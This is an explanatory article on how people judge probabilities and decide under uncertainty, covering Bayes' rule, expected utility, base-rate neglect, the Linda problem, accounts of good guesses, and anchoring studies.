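# How people judge probabilities and why they ignore or simplify uncertainty when they decide

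## What uncertainty is and how a decision can take account of it

Judgment and decision making under uncertainty is the study of how people estimate the chances of events they cannot foresee, and how they choose when the result depends on those events. Psychologists in the field study what people do, while decision theorists, most of them philosophers, economists or statisticians, work out what a person with given beliefs and aims ought to do. Much of the psychology suggests that people rarely calculate probabilities. They judge likelihood by mental shortcuts, and they often simplify again when they have to act. For example, a shop owner may order stock as if the demand she expects were certain, and a driver may treat a small risk of an accident as no risk.

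Telling the harmless ones among these habits from the harmful ones requires a few simple ideas from probability and decision theory.

### Probability as belief and as frequency

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and people use it in at least two senses. The first is a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance is reporting how confident she is. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan held this view in 1847, and in the twentieth century Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the betting analysis, in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

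The prices a person will pay for bets have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a man gives rain a 40% chance and a dry day a 70% chance. He will pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. Together the bets cost him 1.10, and exactly one of them will pay out, so he loses 0.10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

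In the second sense a probability is a proportion. John Venn wrote in 1876, about the shares of boys and girls among births, that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This definition is attractive because anyone can count the cases. But if someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, however fair the coin was. A single event also belongs to many groups. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 can look up men, non-smokers or non-smoking men, and he will probably find a different figure for each.

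Ramsey connected the two senses with an example about toadstools. If a person tends to conclude that a toadstool is unwholesome when he sees that it is yellow, Ramsey argued, the strength of his belief should generally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. Much research on judgment relies on this link because it lets experimenters compare a private belief with a proportion they can check.

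### Distributions and the numbers that stand in for them

The shop owner's decision depends on how many units her customers will want next month, which she does not know. This makes demand an uncertain quantity for her. Suppose she thinks it will be 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 units, each equally likely. These possible values and their probabilities are the distribution of demand.

Several numbers can summarize the uncertainty about demand. The average, or expected value, is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is one third of 3,000 plus one third of 5,000 plus one third of 7,000, or 5,000. The median, or middle value, is also 5,000, since demand is equally likely to fall above or below it. No value is the most likely, because all three have the same probability. The spread describes how far apart the possible values are. The range from lowest to highest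 is 4,000 units. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the expected value, which is about 1,630 units here.

The average and median are equal here only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose the owner instead gives 3,000 units a 45% chance, 5,000 a 25% chance and 7,000 a 30% chance. The most likely value is now 3,000, the median is still 5,000 and the average is 4,700, a level of demand she thinks will not occur. If her supplier asks for "the forecast", she could honestly give any of the three. Each is a point estimate, a single number in place of a distribution, and none of them shows how widely demand might vary. A month in which demand might be 4,900, 5,000 or 5,100 has the same average as the first example but is far easier to plan for.

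### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the arithmetic for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and it can be done by counting. Suppose it rains in a town on 20 days out of 100. Of the 20 rainy days, 16 start cloudy, and of the 80 dry days, 24 do. That makes 40 cloudy starts, 16 of them on rainy days, so a cloudy start raises the probability of rain from 20% to 40%.

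| | Rain | Dry | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Clear morning | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| All mornings | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before she looks out of the window, a resident should put the chance of rain at 20%. If she sees clouds, only the 40 cloudy mornings matter. Rain followed on 16 of them, so the chance is now 40%. If the sky is clear, the chance is 4 in 60, or about 7%. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

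P(rain | cloud) = P(cloud | rain) × P(rain) ÷ P(cloud) = 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4

It is easy to confuse the share of rainy days that start cloudy (80%) with the share of cloudy mornings followed by rain (40%). The second figure is lower because dry days are four times as common as rainy ones. Only 30% of dry days start cloudy, but that still makes 24 cloudy mornings in every 100 days, compared with 16 from rainy days. The 20% that the resident started from is the base rate, or prior probability, and anyone who ignores it will greatly overestimate the chance of rain on a cloudy morning.

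### From a probability to a choice

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy morning, when the chance of rain is 40%. Carrying it is a nuisance whatever the weather, which we can count as a loss of 1, and getting wet is a loss of 5. Going without it means a 40% chance of losing 5 and a 60% chance of losing nothing, which is an average loss of 2. Carrying it means a loss of only 1, so they should take it even though it probably won't rain.

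A neighbour who acts only on the most likely outcome wrongly leaves the umbrella at home. He is right that the day will probably stay dry, but he ignores the 40% chance of rain and the fact that getting caught without an umbrella is five times as bad as carrying one. Given that ratio, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%, well below the 50% above which rain becomes the more likely outcome.

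If the resident carries the umbrella only on the 40 cloudy mornings, over the 100 days she loses 40 from carrying it and 20 from the four times when rain follows a clear morning, for a total of 60. The neighbour never carries one, whatever the sky looks like, because a dry day is more likely even under clouds. His 20 soakings give him a loss of 100, the same as if he had carried an umbrella every day.

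The 1 and the 5 measure how much a person minds, which need not be an amount of money. Decision theorists call such numbers utilities when they run in the other direction, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers more. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if one performs the act:

EU(act) = sum of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

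Expected utility theory is the view that one should choose the act for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also has an umbrella example, with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then yields 5 and leaving it yields 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so this person should leave it at home although it will probably rain. An adviser therefore needs to know how much better or worse the outcomes are for the person deciding, as well as which outcome is most likely and how that person ranks them.

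Money is also not always the right measure. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it pays 10,000 on average. He thought a rich man would be sensible to buy it for 9,000 but a pauper would be foolish to, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

Expected utility is the usual standard for choice under uncertainty, though philosophers and economists still argue over it. Its defenders say that following it gives better results in the long run, and that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if she were following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes four main objections, which concern infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and people who dislike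 risk more than the theory allows. The theory also often predicts real choices badly, but this is a flaw in it as a description of behaviour and does not settle how people should choose.

### The standard procedure and its limits

Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, used the name R.Q.P. (reduce, quantify and plug) for the procedure that formal decision theory recommends. The decision maker reduces the uncertainty by searching thoroughly for information, quantifies what remains, and then plugs the result into a formula that ranks the options. The resident with the umbrella did all three when she looked at the sky, arrived at 40% and compared an average cost of 2 with a cost of 1.

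Few decisions can be made this way. Lipshitz and Strauss pointed out that the information often does not exist or is too ambiguous to use. The second step may be even harder. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote in 1978 that there are many areas in which "nobody knows how to calculate a numerical probability value". People give very different percentages for a phrase such as "quite likely", and in a 1993 study by Erev and Bornstein, which Lipshitz and Strauss cite, using numerical estimates made decisions worse. Building the right formula also takes skill and time, so a cruder rule may sometimes be better.

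The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as in insurance. With uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is too unlike others. Knight thought that most business decisions, and most conduct in general, rest on opinions about situations of this second kind.

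How much Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for a choice is open to dispute. If a probability is a degree of belief, a person can have one about an event that will happen only once and can use it in the formula like any other. Knight himself conceded that the distinction does not affect what people do in a single isolated case, because they turn their opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and treat it as they would any other probability. But the betting analysis behind this view assumes that everyone has one fair price for every bet. Someone facing an unfamiliar market might buy a bet on success at 0.20 and refuse to sell it for less than 0.50. It seems artificial to insist that she has a single number in mind.

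Knight's terms did not become standard. Lipshitz and Strauss collected 14 definitions of uncertainty and related terms from work published between 1960 and 1990, and one 1981 source defined "risk" in the same two ways as "uncertainty". Psychologists commonly use "uncertainty" for both of Knight's cases, which is convenient because people show many of the same habits whether or not anyone knows the odds.

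### Heuristics, biases and what counts as an error

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which set the terms for most later research, compares heuristics to the way people judge distance. The sharper an object looks, the nearer it seems. This rule works fairly well because more distant objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. An error in a predictable direction is called a bias. Biases do not cancel out over many judgments, as random errors tend to. The article describes three heuristics for estimating probabilities and unknown numbers: judging by resemblance, judging by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting from a starting number. Tversky and Kahneman considered all three useful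 in general.

We can check a judgment of distance with a tape measure, but we have no such instrument for judgments of probability, and calling one of them an error presupposes a standard. One candidate is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to obey the laws of probability and so protects him from a Dutch book. Tversky and Kahneman thought this too weak. They imagined a man who believes that tails becomes more likely with every head in a row. He could make all his probabilities consistent with one another, and nobody could build a Dutch book against him. Yet he presumably also believes, as most people do, that earlier tosses don't affect the next one, which is incompatible with his belief about tails. They argued that a rational judge should make his probabilities compatible with everything else he believes, though they admitted that no simple formal test for this exists.

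Another possible standard for probability judgments is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as well calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the statements to which she gives a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other probability. If only 70% of those statements are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are true, she is underconfident. A single false statement doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, since statements that deserve a probability of 0.7 are false three times in ten. Testing calibration therefore takes many judgments, which may be why people seldom notice that they are poorly calibrated. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that people don't naturally group events by the probability they gave them, and without such a tally a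 person cannot discover that only half of her "90% sure" predictions came true. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who typically had several years of practice in giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated, and that most other people were not.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In the town with 20 rainy days in 100, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is one who announces 40% under clouds and 7% under a clear sky. Only the second has what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called "resolution", the ability to sort days into groups on which rain is more or less frequent. With the umbrella costs given earlier, a listener who relies on the first forecaster loses 100 over the 100 days, whether she always carries the umbrella or never does, while one who relies on the second loses 60.

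## Judging how likely something is by resemblance and ease of recall

Most people who judge a probability lack a weather forecaster's practice and have no records to consult, so they rely on their impression of the case or on whatever they can remember. Tversky and Kahneman called the first habit representativeness and the second availability.

Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that in 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for models of how people make inferences. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in 1974, breaking sharply with the psychology of the time.

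### Resemblance and base rates

Representativeness is judging how probable something is by how much it resembles a type or a process. Tversky and Kahneman's opening example is Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail. When people rank possible occupations for a man like Steve by probability, they put them in exactly the same order as when they rank them by how well he fits the stereotypes, so they judge librarian more probable than farmer. There are far more farmers than librarians, which should lower the probability that Steve is a librarian but doesn't change how much he resembles one.

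Resemblance is often a fair guide, because typical things tend to be common. But the more typical of two things is not always the more common, as *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed with a question about Hollywood actresses. Of 105 students, 65% thought it more representative of an actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. People can evidently tell typical from frequent when a question makes them think about the difference.

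In the best-known test of whether people distinguish resemblance from probability, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. One group believed that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch are the starting odds multiplied by how many times more often the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. The starting odds are 70 to 30 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second. Both groups read the same sketches, so their final odds for each one should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. If a sketch fits engineers twice as often as lawyers, the first group should answer 82% and the second 46%.

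The two groups gave essentially the same answers. They knew how to use the proportions, because when they had no sketch they answered 70% and 30%. Tversky and Kahneman also included an intentionally uninformative sketch, which described Dick as 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Nothing in it favours either profession, so the answers should again have been 70% and 30%, but both groups said 50%. This is base-rate neglect, in which people judge a case by its description and disregard how common each possibility was to begin with.

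Some supposed cases of base-rate neglect are less clear. In a review of the field, McKenzie discusses a problem in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue, and in a test under similar conditions he named the right colour 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the probability that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. People's median answer is 80%, as if the base rate did not matter. But Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness who knows that most cabs are green may say "blue" only when he is quite sure. If he does this as well as possible, the right answer is 82%. It is also unclear which cabs to count, since the proportions among those on the road at night might differ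 from those in the city as a whole.

These objections are weaker against the engineers study. The experimenters chose the group's makeup and said that they had drawn from it at random. However informative Dick's sketch is, participants could not justify answering 50% in both conditions.

### Small samples and runs of luck

A sample of any size can resemble the population it came from, so people who judge by resemblance will tend to overlook sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described a town with two hospitals, where about 45 babies are born each day in the larger and about 15 in the smaller. Each hospital counts the days in a year on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Of 95 students, 21 expected more such days at the larger hospital, 21 at the smaller, and 53 about the same number at both. The right answer is the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have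 about 55 such days a year and the larger hospital about 25, because a few extra boys change the percentage more when there are only 15 births.

People make a related mistake when they reason from a sample back to its source. Suppose an urn contains red and white balls, with two thirds in one colour, and people must judge which colour is the majority. One sample has 4 red balls and 1 white, and another has 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first is much stronger evidence for a red majority, because 80% of it is red, compared with 60% of the second. But the second is stronger. Each red ball doubles the odds of a red majority, because it is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn, and each white ball halves them, so only the surplus of red over white matters. Starting from even odds, the first sample's surplus of three gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and the second's surplus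 of four gives 16 to 1.

In problems of this type, people also give odds that are much less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency known as conservatism. This seems to conflict slightly with the engineers study, where people gave the evidence too much weight compared with the base rate. Representativeness is consistent with both findings, since resemblance depends on neither the base rate nor the number of balls, but the findings together show that people don't consistently overreact or consistently underreact to evidence.

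The same habit distorts what people expect of chance. They think a fair coin is more likely to produce H-T-H-T-T-H than H-H-H-T-T-T or H-H-H-H-T-H because only the first looks random, but each exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 64. The gambler's fallacy is the belief, after a long run of red at roulette, that black is due. Gamblers seem to imagine that chance corrects itself, but later results only dilute a run and don't cancel it. If a fair coin has landed heads ten times in a row, we should still expect 50 heads in the next 100 tosses, which would bring the share of heads down to 60 in 110, or about 55%. After 1,000 more tosses instead of 100, it should be about 50.5%.

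Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists also trusted small samples too much. The psychologists expected a true hypothesis to produce a significant result almost regardless of how few people took part, so they ran studies that were too small and read too much into the results. More than 40 years later, according to Cosmos' *Even scientists jump to conclusions and that's a problem*, the pharmacologist Ray Dingledine repeated some of the problems and found that a surprising number of scientists still relied on instinct. The effects also hold in the general public. In a preregistered online replication, 623 people worked through nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, the source of the hospital problem, and eight of the original results reappeared.

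### Ease of recall

Availability is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone may estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This is sensible up to a point, because we generally recall common things more easily than rare ones. But fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall, and they have little to do with frequency.

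Tversky and Kahneman had people listen to lists of well-known men and women and then say which sex had more names. The men were more famous in some lists and the women in others, and each time listeners wrongly said that the more famous sex had more names. McKenzie describes a similar pattern for causes of death, with many people wrongly believing that homicide kills more people than diabetes. News coverage may be part of the reason, since Combs and Slovic found in 1979 that newspapers ran three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed 100 times as many people.

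Ease of imagining can mislead people in the same way as ease of remembering. When people estimated how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people, the median answer was 70. For committees of eight, it was 20. The true number is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two members leaves a different group of eight behind. Pairs are easy to imagine, while groups of eight overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people also judge the dangers of an expedition by imagining what might go wrong, so a few vivid disasters can make it seem very risky, while dangers nobody thinks of are left out of the judgment.

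They also used availability to explain an odd result of Chapman and Chapman's. People saw diagnoses of imaginary mental patients and a drawing of a person by each patient, and later greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Suspicion and peculiar eyes are so naturally associated that people remembered them as occurring together, even when the two were negatively correlated in the data they had seen.

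The most famous demonstration of availability is also one of the weakest. Most people wrongly judge that more English words begin with r than have r as their third letter. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words are easier to recall by their first letter than by their third. But they had tested only five consonants, all of them more common in third place. Most consonants are more common in first place, so someone who applies this general pattern to r will make the same mistake without relying on ease of recall. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters and found that ease of recall did not predict people's estimates, which roughly followed the true proportions.

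A later word test avoids this weakness. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with n in the sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n in the sixth place, so the second number cannot be smaller. Yet the median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with n in the sixth place. Students also found "ing" words easier to recall, listing an average of 6.4 in a minute, compared with 2.9 for the wider pattern.

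### The Linda problem

People's judgments about the "ing" words break the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. The most discussed violation is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

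This is a mistake whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the longer statement is true, the shorter one must be true too, but the shorter one would also be true if Linda were a bank teller who had lost interest in feminism. The longer statement therefore cannot be more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman separately tested whether people judge probability by resemblance. They asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. As expected, 85% ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. When people instead ranked eight statements about her by probability, their average ranking was almost identical to the average ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of 0.98.

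One objection is that people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the usual answer doesn't break the rules of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions of the question, partly to exclude this reading and partly to make the right answer easier to see.

| Version of the question | Who answered | Share who favoured the longer statement |
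|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

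The "whether or not" version rules out the alternative reading almost explicitly, yet 57% of the students still made the error. That is down from 82%, which suggests that misreading explains some of the answers. Statistical training helped with this version, but it had made no difference when the two statements were part of a longer list. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman presented students with both the argument from inclusion and the argument that Linda is more like a feminist, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

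Doctors did no better when judging patients' symptoms. Internists considered a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. In problems like this, an average of 91% of their rankings rated the typical and unusual symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

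How often people make this error depends a good deal on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that a small reward for the right answer made it much less common, and that it was rarer still when people could discuss the problem in pairs or groups of three. Many people can evidently find the rule when they have a reason to look for it or when someone points it out.

### Single events and frequencies

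Gigerenzer made a more basic objection in the early 1990s. If a probability is a proportion in a series of cases, as some people hold, then probability theory does not apply to a single fact such as Linda's job, and students who put the statements in the "wrong" order have broken none of its laws. He also argued that people reason far better about counts, which they meet in everyday life, than about the probability of one event. In support of this, far fewer people make the error when the experimenter describes 100 women like Linda and asks how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

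Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996. They had reported the effect of counts themselves in 1983, and they explained it differently. A question about 100 women, they said, makes it easy to see that the feminist bank tellers are a subset of the bank tellers. They also defended judgments about single events, saying that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not anyone can put a number on either. This seems right, and the bet on Linda shows the same thing without using the word "probability", because anyone who would win by betting on "feminist bank teller" would also win by betting on "bank teller".

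They also argued that counting does not remove the error when nobody sees both questions. If one group estimates the number of bank tellers and another the number of feminist bank tellers, the second group can still give the higher figure. The "ing" result has the same form, and it concerned frequencies from the start. Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error, since "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group. Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published them in 2001. Cheng, Fong and colleagues later repeated that work with 1,032 people, using some phrases that allow that reading and some that don't. They found the error for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it.

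Counts help with base rates as well. Natural frequencies are counts of cases that reflect the base rate. Out of every 100 cabs, for example, the witness would call 12 blue cabs and 17 green ones blue. A reader given those counts only has to see that 12 of the 29 cabs called blue are actually blue. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 4% of people solve such problems when the information is given as probabilities and about 24% when it is given as natural frequencies. This is a large improvement, but about three in four people still get the answer wrong. Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues (2019), in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe a partial explanation from Weber, Binder and Krauss, who found that many people translate the counts back into probabilities before they start.

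Gigerenzer was therefore right that wording matters a lot, but the errors also occur when questions are not about single events. Other critics asked how far the experimental results apply to everyday judgment. Researchers chose problems in which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, so the error rates do not measure how often the shortcut misleads people in ordinary life. McKenzie notes that articles reporting poor performance attracted more citations than those reporting good performance, so the literature may also have exaggerated how badly people judge. The theory was also vague about when people would use each shortcut.

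### The Linda answer as a good guess

When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the problem with students afterwards, one accepted the conjunction rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Several later writers have taken this remark seriously. People who choose "feminist bank teller" may be giving the better guess, since a good guess need not be the most probable statement.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, start from a student, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Judging by past students, the chance that he goes to Yale is 38%, to Harvard 30%, to Stanford 20% and to NYU 12%. If someone asks where he will go, "Yale" is a natural guess, while "not Yale" is a strange one although its probability is 62%. "One of those four" is certain to be true and useless. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and they propose a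 formula for the result:

value of a guess = probability that it is true × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out)

J is a number of 1 or more that measures how much the guesser cares about being specific. If J is 1, the best guess is the statement most likely to be true. A higher J gives more weight to being specific, and when J is above 10.25, the best guess about Latif is just "Yale".

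Linda may or may not be a feminist and may or may not be a bank teller, which gives four possible answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist, whatever her job. "Bank teller" then has a probability of 10% and "feminist bank teller" 8%. If J is 5, their values are 0.10 × 5^(1/2), or 0.22, and 0.08 × 5^(3/4), or 0.27. The longer statement is slightly less probable but a good deal more informative, and with these beliefs it is the better guess whenever J is above 2.44.

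The account explains some findings that resemblance does not obviously explain. It implies that the error should become more common as the added detail becomes more likely. Tentori and Crupi tested this in 2012 with a man called Mark who holds some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. When he held more tickets, more people rated "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The error also occurs when the events are unrelated and there is no character sketch for them to resemble. In a 1986 study by Yates and Carlson, 56% of people made it when the two events were a governor raising a state income tax and an actress winning an Academy Award. The account also implies that the error should fade when people estimate counts, because "4 women" is no more specific an answer than "10 women", and the error does fade then.

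Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar explanation in 1983 but thought it unlikely that people would interpret a request to rank statements by probability as a request to rank them by information value. Dorst and Mandelkern answer that people evaluate guesses whenever they form or state an opinion they are unsure of, and have little practice in separating this from judging probability. That is plausible, but the weight J can vary between people and between questions, so almost any single answer fits some value of J. The account is better tested against patterns like the lottery tickets. Dorst and Mandelkern leave open that resemblance and misreading also contribute.

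Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, think that a guess gives a listener a rough picture of the speaker's whole probability distribution. Suppose you give Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be right than "Germany", but it is a worse guess because it suggests that you rate Italy above France. In their model, a listener assumes that the outcomes you mention are equally probable, and more probable than those you leave out. The best guess is the one that leaves the listener's distribution closest to yours.

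Quillien and colleagues suppose that a speaker gives Linda a 60% chance of being a feminist and, independently, a 5% chance of being a bank teller. They assume that the listener gives each outcome included in the speaker's guess twice the probability of each outcome outside it.

| | What the speaker believes | What a listener infers from "bank teller" | What a listener infers from "feminist bank teller" |
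|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist, not a bank teller | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| Neither | 38% | 17% | 20% |
| Feminist bank teller | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 2% | 33% | 20% |

Both statements describe Linda poorly, since she is probably not a bank teller at all, but "bank teller" is worse. It scores 0.89 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while "feminist bank teller" scores 0.72. This divergence is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

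Quillien and colleagues used boxes of coloured balls to test guesses on which the two theories disagree. When a box held 5 balls of one colour, 3 each of two others and 1 of a fourth, many more people guessed one colour or three colours than guessed two. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula cannot produce this pattern, because for any fixed J, if one colour is a better guess than two, then two must be better than three. The pattern makes sense if the aim is to convey a distribution, because a speaker who names two colours has to pick one of the two equally common ones, which wrongly suggests that it is more common than the other.

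This is good evidence about how people guess the colour of a ball. Quillien and colleagues applied their model to the Linda problem without running a new experiment on it, and they too expect the error to have other causes. The model also takes as given the possibilities that speaker and listener have in mind. If people think only of "red" and "not red", the best guess about the same box may change. It also doesn't explain how people work out a whole distribution in the few seconds they take to answer.

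Bets are the hardest case for both theories, because being informative or conveying one's beliefs doesn't help a gambler win. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence looks more like the die because it has more green, but it can never turn up without the shorter one. Among students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Quillien and colleagues say such bets misapply a generally useful habit, and Dorst and Mandelkern agree that they are mistakes. Neither theory explains why so many people keep to the habit when only the probability of winning matters.

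## Estimating an uncertain number: anchors, extreme predictions and narrow ranges

Many decisions depend on a number that nobody knows yet, such as next month's sales or a new teacher's performance in five years. People who estimate such a number tend to stay too close to any figure they have just considered. They also make forecasts that are more extreme than their evidence justifies, and when they give a range, it is usually too narrow.

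### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people given 10 and 45% among people given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

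People can also supply the starting number themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Few people can finish the calculation in that time, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The first three give 336 in the descending version and only 6 in the ascending one. The median estimate was 2,250 in the descending group and 512 in the ascending group, which had the lower starting point. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

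Experience does not seem to prevent anchoring. According to the book chapter *Anchoring effect*, Englich and Mussweiler found in 2001 that prosecutors' demands influenced the sentences chosen by trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience. But a judge may learn something from a prosecutor's demand about how serious the case is, so moving toward it is less clearly a mistake than moving toward a number on a wheel.

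Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment: people start at the anchor, move toward a more plausible value and stop too soon. If so, people who have less time to adjust should end up nearer the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). The anchoring effect vanished in two of the studies, where people could respond faster because they answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The researchers would discard this version of the model, but they still think another adjustment model is the most promising approach.

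Researchers have proposed several rival explanations for anchoring. Mussweiler and Strack proposed in 1999 that people who compare a quantity with an anchor look for reasons why the anchor might be right. Someone who wonders whether 65% of UN members are African will think of many African countries, which then come to mind easily when she makes her estimate. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate a key result of this theory. Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the scale without changing their beliefs about the quantity, so 45% seems modest to someone who has just considered 65%. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping adjustment early can be a sensible use of limited time, since each further adjustment takes effort and may improve the estimate only a little.

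Anchoring has a large effect on average, whatever its cause. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 results. In the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, estimates were about 0.8 standard deviations higher after the high anchor. If estimates follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

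The meta-analysis also found that anchoring was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when people came across it in passing, and when they had an incentive to be accurate. The wheel of fortune is therefore unusual, because its numbers were openly random and still had a strong effect. The weaker effect of random numbers suggests that people often take an anchor as a hint about the answer, which is reasonable if whoever mentioned it might know something about the subject.

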